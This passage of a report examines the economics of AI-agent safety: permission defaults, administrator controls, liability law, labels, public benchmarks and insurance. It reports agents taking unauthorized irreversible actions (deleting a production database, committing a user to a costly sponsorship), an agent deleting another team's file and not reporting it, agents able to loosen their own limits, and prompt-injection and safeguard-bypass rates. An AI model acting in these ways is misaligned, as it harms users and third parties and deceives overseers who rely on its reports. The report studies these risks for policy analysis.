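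Enterprise customers, and those who reach Claude through a cloud company or their own software, at first kept manual approval as the default so that administrators could consider the change. Automated review is now the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's documentation. On October 22, the company said most other Claude apps would follow within about a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

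Manual approval remains the default for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Recent versions also default to it for scripts that run unattended, where an action that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

The new default mostly affected people who had never picked a mode. Those who had chosen a different mode kept it, although Claude Code might offer once to switch them. A developer who had made bypass mode their default, and so had the least protection, would stay in that mode unless they accepted the offer.

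Claude Code now gives users who are annoyed by prompts a safer option than Vista did. When it asks them to approve a shell command, they can approve it and switch to automated review. Prompts can also have their own defaults. For example, if an agent tries to delete the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user even in bypass mode. If the user doesn't answer the terminal prompt within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. An agent working overnight can therefore continue with something else, and the user doesn't lose files by missing the prompt.

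### How other agents compare

Codex relies first on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, it asks the user for permission to go beyond the sandbox unless someone has turned on automated review. In a folder without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, so it has to ask before it changes or deletes anything.

The two defaults can lead to different behavior on the same task. If a programmer asks the agent to install a package that the project already lists, Claude Code's automated review normally allows it, but Codex has to ask because the download requires network access. Codex's limit is easier to predict, while Claude Code's default causes fewer interruptions but depends more on a model's judgment.

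The table adds three products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025. Their defaults may have changed since.

| Agent | What it can do by default | Who approves sensitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Read files and edit the project; other actions usually go to review | A separate model |
| Codex | Edit the workspace without network access | The user |
| ChatGPT Agent | Browse and run commands on a computer hosted by OpenAI | The user, for steps such as checkout |
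| Perplexity Comet | Carry out a web task without stopping once it has begun | Nobody |
| HubSpot Breeze | Work with a company's databases and internal tools | The user, though agents that start automatically can run without approval |

Staufer and colleagues found that consumer products tend to include protections, while platforms on which businesses build their own agents often leave the choice to the customer. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, for example, offer optional safety modules. Seven of the 13 business products had documented ways to set up protections but no documented sandbox or other containment.

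When a safety module is optional, it is usually off by default. If the average effect of defaults that Jachimowicz and colleagues found across studies applied here, about one customer in four would lack the module only because of that default. Businesses may choose more deliberately than the people in those studies, but a small firm without security staff may not.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents. They relied on public information and did not test the products, so some of these agents may have undocumented protections. Either way, a buyer can't tell from the documentation what the default settings prevent.

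### What administrators can lock

A company's default doesn't by itself stop employees from changing modes. In Claude Code, an employee can override the company's starting mode when launching a session, or switch modes later with a keystroke. To prevent employees from using a mode, an administrator has to disable it, and Anthropic's documentation describes separate settings for disabling automated review and bypass mode. Administrators can also forbid particular actions, and those rules apply even in bypass mode.

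If the administrator hasn't blocked bypass mode, Claude Code makes it somewhat harder to enter than the other modes. The user has to enable it before the session starts and accept a one-time warning that they are responsible for what happens. These steps may make someone pause the first time, but they are a weak barrier for a person who is interrupted by permission prompts every day.

Claude Code also tries to close the kind of gap that worried Windows users. A project's settings file can't turn on bypass mode, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's code doesn't inherit the stranger's choice of protection. Automated review also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, because the agent could use them to loosen its own limits.

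In Codex, administrators can require the sandbox and restrict who or what may approve exceptions. OpenAI does this for its own staff, ruling out full access and turning on automated review, so employees can work with few interruptions but can't turn off the sandbox. By April, automated review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

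Locking the wrong settings can reduce protection. If an administrator disables automated review but forgets to disable bypass mode, employees must choose between constant prompts and almost no protection, as Windows Vista users did. If the administrator disables both, employees have to approve actions manually, and many will stop reading the prompts. Some may use a different agent on a personal account, where the company's rules don't apply.

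### Whether competition makes defaults more permissive

If two agents write equally good code, many new users will prefer the one that finishes their first task without stopping. Few will check what it did to avoid stopping, and most won't have an accident for a long time. A company that loosens its default could gain customers quickly, and its rivals might have to follow. Inconvenience can drive away even people who work on security. DeVaan, while defending the Windows prompts, mentioned switching banks because of a convoluted new login procedure.

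Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced interruptions, but neither company has made unrestricted access the default in its coding agent. Anthropic also took on the cost of automated review for many customers, and later versions of its agent block more actions, such as scanning neighboring machines on a network. A simple race to remove limits would not produce these changes. Still, the August default reduced protection for people who had read every prompt carefully and didn't switch back.

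The order in which Anthropic changed its defaults doesn't show whether competition drove the changes. Individuals can change provider more easily than large companies can, so competition could explain why Anthropic changed the default for individuals first. Anthropic's own explanation, that administrators needed time to review the change, fits equally well. Complaints can also lead a company to loosen a default without much competition, as when Microsoft cut Vista's prompts while it dominated the market for desktop operating systems.

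Better evidence would come from testing each new release of the leading agents, in its default settings, on the same mix of harmless and harmful actions. If the defaults blocked a shrinking share of the harmful actions, particularly just after a rival had loosened its own default, competition would be a likely cause. If they blocked fewer harmless actions but just as many harmful ones, the safeguards would be getting more accurate.

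Companies could also repeat Microsoft's trial by randomly giving new users a stricter or looser default, then comparing how many people in each group changed the setting, how many left for a rival, and how much damage their agents did. Outsiders could test the defaults of products they can buy, but only the companies can assign defaults at random and see who leaves. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

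## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database. The programmer who started the agent, the programmer's employer, the business that built the agent into a product and the provider that trained the model could each have taken steps to prevent the loss. Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm, determines which of them has a financial reason to take those steps.

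### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

Economists who study accident law generally want a loss to fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to agents, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work.

Which party can most easily prevent harm depends on the accident. A company can keep a backup that the agent can't reach. A provider can improve a classifier once for all its users, who would otherwise each have to read thousands of prompts. A travel agency that lets an agent make bookings can cap the agent's spending. Often several parties need to act, and any party that bears none of the loss has little reason to.

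In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging network operators for attacks that start on their networks. The operators could then press their customers to install protection, or include it in the subscription. Making an agent's provider liable for harm to strangers would work in much the same way.

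### How the user's share changes the choice

In the earlier example, a programmer spends $1,917 worth of time a year answering permission prompts, which stop 13.6% of dangerous actions. If the one accident expected each year would cost $50,000, the prompts prevent an average of $6,800 of losses a year. The programmer saves only the share of those losses that they would have paid themselves.

| Programmer's share of the loss | Programmer's yearly saving | Saving minus the cost of prompts | Accident size at which prompts pay |
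|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6,800 | +$4,883 | $14,100 |
| 50% | $3,400 | +$1,483 | $28,200 |
| 10% | $680 | −$1,237 | $141,000 |

In every row, the prompts are worth having when everyone's losses are counted, but a programmer who bears only 10% of the loss has good reason to turn them off. If strangers bear the other 90% and can't recover it, nobody involved in the sale has a financial reason to object.

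If the provider has to pay that 90%, it has to cover the cost through its prices. Suppose that, without any check, one user in a hundred has a $50,000 accident each year. The provider would owe an average of $450 per user, or $37.50 a month. Automated review that stopped 89% of those accidents would cut this to about $4 a month. A liable provider would have to charge roughly $33 a month more for an unchecked agent, so even users who didn't care about harm to strangers would have a reason to choose the checked one.

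Liability helps safety-constrained agents compete only if victims can also make the permissive rival pay, and only if the loss would otherwise fall on someone outside the sale. In Tsoy's model, moving existing accident costs from deployers to the provider changed nothing because the two sides adjusted their fees to match. A stranger whose records the agent leaks has no fee with either side that could be adjusted to cover the loss.

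### Card fraud and the burden of proof

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that cash-machine fraud depended on who was liable for it. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

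The American rule followed *Judd v. Citibank*, a court case Anderson describes in *Liability and Computer Security*. Citibank argued that its systems were infallible, so Dorothy Judd must have made the withdrawals she disputed. The judge ruled that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. From then on, American banks had to refund disputed electronic payments within 30 days unless they could prove attempted fraud.

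British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. American banks could gain only the hardware's security benefit and saw little point in buying it, so Anderson concluded that it mainly helped British banks fight claims. In high-risk cities such as New York, American banks put cameras at cash machines to settle disputes.

British bank customers who disputed withdrawals could end up worse off. Banks admitted an error rate of one in 34,000, or about 30,000 of the country's billion transactions a year. Yet when a police constable disputed six withdrawals totaling £460, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The bank's technical witness was the manager who had written its system twenty years earlier and still ran it.

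Anderson's evidence comes partly from cases in which he advised, and the countries differed in more than their liability rules, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also suggests that if users had to prove an agent was at fault, its provider might pay for records that help it win disputes, whether or not they prevent accidents.

### What mandatory refunds did in Britain

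A recent British policy on authorized push payment scams provides better measurements. In these scams, a criminal tricks people into sending money from their own accounts. The victims approve the payments themselves, much as users approve an agent's commands, and many firms used to hold the customer responsible for the loss.

Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to refund eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who didn't take enough care, but neither exception applies when a customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam.

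According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, the value of APP scams in the policy's first year was about 21%, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level. The rules took effect for every firm at once, so there was no control group. The PSR announced that the fall was "due to the policy", but Frontier Economics says only that the policy appears to have been a key driver.

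The differences between firms are the best evidence that the refund requirement worked. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures might have improved anyway, since they had more room to do so. But one firm told Frontier Economics that the requirement was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included machine-learning checks, holds on risky payments and clearer warnings. Another policy, publishing firms' fraud figures, had little direct effect on their fraud prevention, and there was no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

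Victims also recovered a larger share of their losses, up from 54% to 65% when scams outside the policy are included. For eligible claims alone, the PSR (2026) puts the share at 88% over the 18 months to March 2026. Firms' total refunds did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the more generous refunds, but firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Their stronger checks added friction mainly to riskier payments, and use of the payment system kept growing.

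Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the policy doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the policy caused that entire increase, its net effect is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain per year, after allowing for scams that victims had not yet reported. The true benefit may be larger, because fraud might have grown without the policy.

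### Who pays for an agent's mistakes now

The contract usually matters most in deciding how a loss is split between a provider and its customer. Software contracts often cap what a customer can recover. If the cap is one year's fees, a customer paying $20 a month can recover at most $240 of a $50,000 loss and bears the rest.

Providers sometimes give business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs if someone else sues them. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, began offering indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output. These indemnities don't help a company whose agent has deleted the company's database. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but a contract between provider and deployer doesn't compensate other people the agent harms.

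Other companies can also refuse to pay for an agent's mistakes. JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026, that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

A company can't escape liability by claiming its AI is a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

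California has since written a similar principle into law. AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That includes a user who left an agent running in bypass mode. But the law removes only this defense and doesn't make anyone automatically liable. AGORA's *California AB 316*, a machine-generated summary, notes that defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

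The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by imposing strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, and ActuIA explains that a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells it under its own brand. If a defect in the agent causes injury, psychological harm or the destruction of non-professional data, the company must compensate the victims and can't use its terms of service to avoid paying.

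| Rule | Harm it covers | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Any harm for which a plaintiff sues | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Discrimination in important decisions that software influenced | Developers and deployers, according to their relative fault | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
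| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury, psychological harm, loss of non-professional data | Companies that make an agent or sell it under their brand | National laws due by December 9, 2026 |

The directive does not cover the accidents coding agents are best known for. A family whose photographs an agent erased might have a claim, but PocketOS would not have had one for its production database, because the data were used for professional purposes. The directive excludes purely financial losses too. Victims must also show that the agent was defective, and it isn't clear whether missing one dangerous command in nine makes an automated reviewer defective.

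A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies for carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers had split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. One Green member argued for them by pointing out that people never call a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

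In the United States, lawsuits may make permissiveness expensive for AI providers before new statutes do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for younger users lead the industry. The suits concern a chatbot's conversations, so even a victory for the states would do little to settle who is liable when an agent deletes a database. But a large award would give every provider a reason to refuse some requests that users want answered. States can also sue over harms spread across many people, few of whom would go to court alone.

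### What a click on "approve" proves

Companies that write custom software often ask the client to sign off on every small change to the specification. According to Anderson, they do this less to control changes than to make it harder for the client to sue. An agent's permission prompt could work the same way. It gives users a chance to stop a mistake, and if they approve the action without noticing the mistake, it leaves a record that they agreed.

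Suppose a provider is liable for the $50,000 yearly accident unless the user approved a prompt, in which case the user bears the loss. On average, the prompts prevent $6,800 of harm and shift the other $43,200 to the user. The provider saves the full $50,000, so it has a strong reason to keep showing prompts that it knows people barely read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar problem in current law, where the person who approved the last step faces liability but the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

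Legal scholars have begun to work out when an approval should count. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

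Yao would have a court use the agent's logs to answer four questions about the harmful step:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Did a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making an irreversible change or a legal commitment, without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship served the man's goal, but he had never approved it. Yao would therefore look first at whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If the man had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts, he would bear some of the fault.

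Switching to an autonomous mode could also increase the user's share of the fault under this proposal, as long as the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. The choice would not excuse everything the agent did afterward, because a user who lets an agent send replies without asking has not agreed to let it invent accusations against a third party. By this reasoning, accepting Claude Code's one-time warning about bypass mode would probably count against a programmer whose agent deleted a project, but would protect Anthropic much less if the agent published something defamatory. Yao proposes this framework for courts, which may not adopt it.

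*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an agent starts other agents whose actions the user can't observe, the developer can't escape liability by blaming the user for not stepping in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that because there are published accounts of agents taking unauthorized, irreversible actions, deployers know or ought to know about such harm. After the PocketOS accident, a company that lets its staff use bypass mode on a live database will find it harder to claim that such harm surprised it.

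Juries may shift blame in ways the law doesn't intend. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in written cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% blamed the AI in at least one.

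The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of this shift came from everyone's share growing proportionally, but in 26 judgments the victim or user took on more than a proportional increase. One participant had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

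In the deleted-data case, participants assigned the victim an average of 41% of the fault. In many American states, that would cut the victim's compensation by 41%, and in some, a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case so that the victim would get a lot of the blame, and their participants decided individually rather than deliberating as a jury would. They also didn't vary whether the user had clicked to approve the deletion, so the effect of that approval on a jury remains untested.

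### Careless users

If someone else pays for accidents, users have less reason to prevent them. However, when American banks refunded every customer who complained, false claims cost each bank only about $15,000 a year. British bankers predicted that the same policy would bring them a very large number of false claims.

The newer British policy showed no sign of making customers careless either. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had taken too little care, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. This is weak evidence, because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and it couldn't have made the others less careful. Some firms also said they found it hard to prove carelessness even when they suspected it.

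Agent users may respond more strongly, because they can trade protection for speed by changing a single setting. A rule could make the provider pay when a check it controls fails, but leave a larger share of the loss with users who deliberately switch that check off. This would give the provider a reason to make the check work and users a reason to keep it on. Providers would have to explain the user's share clearly in the warning before bypass mode, or users would learn about it only after an accident.

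### Missing evidence

A victim may not be able to tell whether the agent, the user's instructions or a faulty tool caused the harm, or even whether an agent was involved. Whoever has to prove the cause will often lose, as bank customers did. Several British criminal prosecutions collapsed after the defense demanded the bank's security records and the bank refused.

Yao would require the company that controls an agent's logs to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and actions. A court could then hold missing records against the company. The EU directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective. But detailed logs can contain clients' secrets, a problem that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also raised.

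### Companies that can't pay

A company with $1 million in assets can lose at most 1% of the damage from a $100 million accident. If it weighs the cost of precautions only against its own expected losses, it will spend far too little on preventing such an accident. A small permissive rival could therefore undercut a large provider that would have to pay in full. The same limit applies to the largest companies if an agent contributes to a catastrophe such as a biological weapon attack, because no provider could compensate everyone harmed.

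Joint and several liability addresses part of the problem by letting a victim collect the full compensation from any one of the companies at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for careless deployers and users of generative AI. In their example of a $100,000 injury, the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and the other 98%. If the defendant with 98% of the fault can't pay, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from the other. Large companies would have reason to check how careful their smaller partners were, but some would stop working with startups. The rule also doesn't help a victim if a jury shifts the blame to them.

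A foreign developer may have money but no assets that a local court can reach. The EU directive deals with this by letting victims claim from the company that imported the product or from the developer's authorized representative in the EU. If a user downloads an agent directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer or representative.

### Excessive caution and open models

Liability can also make a provider too cautious. Suppose that answering a biologist's question earns the provider one cent and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $50,000 claim. The expected claim is five cents, so the provider does better to refuse, even if the answer is worth $5 to the biologist. Charging more for risky questions would solve this in principle, but a flat subscription charges the same for every question.

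Some of those users would turn to open-weight models, for which there may be no seller to sue. A company that runs an open model for its customers, or builds a commercial agent on one, can still be sued, and AB 316 applies to people who modify or use a model as well as those who develop it. However, the EU directive exempts free, open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. A person who runs such a model at home may be the only defendant, and probably can't pay for serious harm.

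If providers of commercial agents respond to liability by refusing more security work, the researchers and criminals they turn away can both use an open model, and victims of an attack will then have no provider to claim from. The rise in British scams that sent money abroad is a warning about this kind of displacement.

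## Labels, insurance and verified access

A company choosing between two agents might pay more for the safer one if it could tell them apart. The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses used cars to show what happens when buyers can't. In the version Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore give in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), a town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons stay on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000.

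Anderson and Moore argue that software works the same way. Buyers have no good reason to trust a vendor's assurances about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to provide it. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either.

Suppose a careful agent is worth $30 a month to a business and costs $26 to supply, while a careless one is worth $20 and costs $18. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to 20 + 10*q* dollars, where *q* is the share of agents that are careful. If half are careful, buyers will pay at most $25, so the careful provider loses at least a dollar on every sale. It can cover its costs only if buyers believe that at least 60% of agents are careful. Below that, buyers end up with careless agents, even though a careful one at $27 would serve them better and still earn its provider a profit.

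Agents also have a problem that used cars don't, because the user sees every refusal and blocked command but not the accident that a blocked command would have caused. A week's trial of a careful agent and a permissive one can therefore make the careful one look worse. Reputation corrects for faults that show up often, such as bad code, but not for accidents that most users never have.

### What agent makers disclose

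At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in their index and no information about outside testing for 23. They looked for eight kinds of safety information per agent, or 240 entries, and 135 were empty. The share of empty entries was highest for business products (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one each. Some of these developers may have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to submit corrections, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

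The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, in theory, if sellers can prove their quality cheaply, nearly all of them will. The best seller does so first, buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, and the next best has to follow, until only the worst seller has nothing to show. This works only if buyers can check the results, compare them, and notice who has published none. Agent makers run different tests on different versions of their products, and results for a model may not hold for the agent built on it. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep far more often in one product than in another.

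Business platforms mostly publish certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which concern how a company manages information security. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents work inside customers' databases, also hired an outside firm to try to break in, but didn't publish the method or the results. A buyer can learn that HubSpot has passed an audit of its data handling, but not how often its agents change the wrong record.

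*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that customers pay only for the safety they can see. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which helped its reputation for trustworthiness. The comparison is consistent with the lemons argument but can't prove it, because a company growing that fast could have lost some customers over a poor grade without anyone noticing.

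### What people pay for on a label

A label gives the seller a reason to invest in safety by letting buyers see what they are paying for. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tested this on internet-connected devices in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023). The study gave its 180 participants an incentive to state what they would really pay. Participants would pay a significant premium for better practices. They most valued having their data stored in the cloud without identifying details. They valued multi-factor authentication least, mainly because they expected it to be a nuisance.

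Both features protect the device's owner, but only the second takes effort every time. If buyers of agents think the same way, a label would help sell a sandbox or automated review more than permission prompts, and would help least with a refusal that protects strangers.

In a larger British experiment by Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), shoppers preferred devices with a security label. For two of the labels, they would have paid as much for security as for extra functions. The choices were hypothetical, so they probably overstate what people would spend in a shop. An agent's user can also pay for the labeled product and switch its protection off the next day, whereas buying a camera is a single decision.

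Labels can also attract untrustworthy sellers. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman checked websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, against a database of unsafe sites. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little checking before giving out seals, and a dubious site had more to gain from one than a shop that people already trusted. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and sites that carried it appeared slightly safer than others.

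The two agents in the earlier example show why a weak seal fails. If a seal convinces buyers that an agent is careful, either provider can charge $30. The careless provider then makes $12 per customer, compared with $4 for the careful one, because it skips the expensive safeguards. It can therefore outbid the careful provider for the seal. A certifier can prevent this only with a test that careless agents usually fail. It also has to repeat the test, since an agent that passed in March may run on a different model by June.

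### A public comparison of agents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan opened on December 1, 2026, works more like a consumer magazine than a certification seal. Gray Swan chooses which models to test and publishes every result. The tracker has 17 sets of tests, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

The result that drew the most attention concerns reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring without properly doing the job. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

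| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or nearly the same as Neon's. The gap between these models and the bottom two is far too wide to be due to chance.

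A test of prompt injection produces a different order. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, puts the probability of a successful injection over 15 different attacks at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Claude models were close behind the best Gemini ones. A business whose agent reads email from strangers should care more about this ranking than about the first, and a single overall grade would hide the difference between them.

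The tracker changes developers' incentives by giving them a public score to defend, but it is too new to show whether buyers will act on it. Cheating is a promising behavior to report because it directly harms customers when an agent fakes its work. However, the score doesn't measure how often the agent interrupts its user or refuses harmless requests, and a model could earn a low cheating score partly by giving up on hard tasks. The reports also cover models rather than the agents customers buy, which have particular permissions and defaults.

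Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, Faisal reports, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. TRUSTe likewise depended on money from the companies it certified. Gray Swan does at least publish bad results, and developers can't keep a model out of the table by not applying.

Its misuse scores present a different problem. A single attempt to bypass the chemical weapons safeguards succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. An ordinary customer gains little from the stricter model, and someone seeking dangerous help can use the same list to find the model with the weakest safeguards. Publishing such scores is more useful for pressuring developers, through regulators and the press, than for winning them customers.

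### How insurance could reward constraints

An insurer that misjudges an agent's safety loses money, so it has a reason to find out what buyers can't. If one user in a hundred has a $50,000 accident each year and automated review stops 89% of these accidents, as assumed earlier, the insurer expects to pay out $500 a year for each unprotected user and $55 for each protected one. With 30% added for its costs and profit, the annual premiums are $650 and about $72. A user who would never have noticed a one-in-a-hundred risk then saves about $48 a month in premiums by keeping automated review on.

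To offer those two prices, the insurer has to know which customers keep it on. If the insurer can't tell, and half of them do, it has to charge everyone about $361. Careful users would then pay five times the premium that fits their risk, so many would drop the cover, and the insurer would have to raise its price toward $650 for the careless users who remained. The insurer is in the same position as the car buyer in Akerlof's market. A company whose administrator has locked bypass mode, and can prove it with settings and logs, is better placed to get the lower price than a freelancer who promises never to use it.

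Fire insurance offers an early example of the right kind of competition, in which customers of the more permissive insurer pay for the added risk themselves. In 1781 the Philadelphia Contributionship stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because the trees got in the way of fighting fires. A rival company opened three years later and insured those houses for a higher premium.

Insurance against cyberattacks has a more mixed record. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined the pricing formulas that American insurers had filed with regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, while others adjusted it for a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas considered a company's security measures, which insurers learned about from questionnaires. A 2021 report from RUSI, a British think tank, concluded that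 cyber insurance had not yet lived up to hopes that it would improve companies' security. After heavy losses from ransomware, however, insurers began to require measures such as multi-factor authentication.

An insurer's questionnaire is useful only if the answers are accurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems, but after an attack Travelers found that the company used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that tells its insurer that nobody uses bypass mode on live databases could lose its coverage in the same way after an engineer uses it on one.

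### What insurers exclude and cover

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

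If an insurance policy excludes all losses caused by AI agents, a company that confines its agents to a sandbox has no more cover than one that lets them run unchecked on its servers. Having to bear the full amount of any loss for which it is legally responsible may make a company more careful, but the company also loses the advice an insurer might have given about which precautions were worth paying for.

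Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $50,000 accident. If the accidents are independent, it will pay for around 100, or $5 million, in a typical year. If the customers all depend on the same model, there might be no accidents for decades until a faulty update causes all 10,000 in a week, costing $500 million. If such an update has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average yearly loss is still $5 million, but an insurer with $50 million in reserve would survive only the independent accidents. Shared failures are a realistic worry because almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

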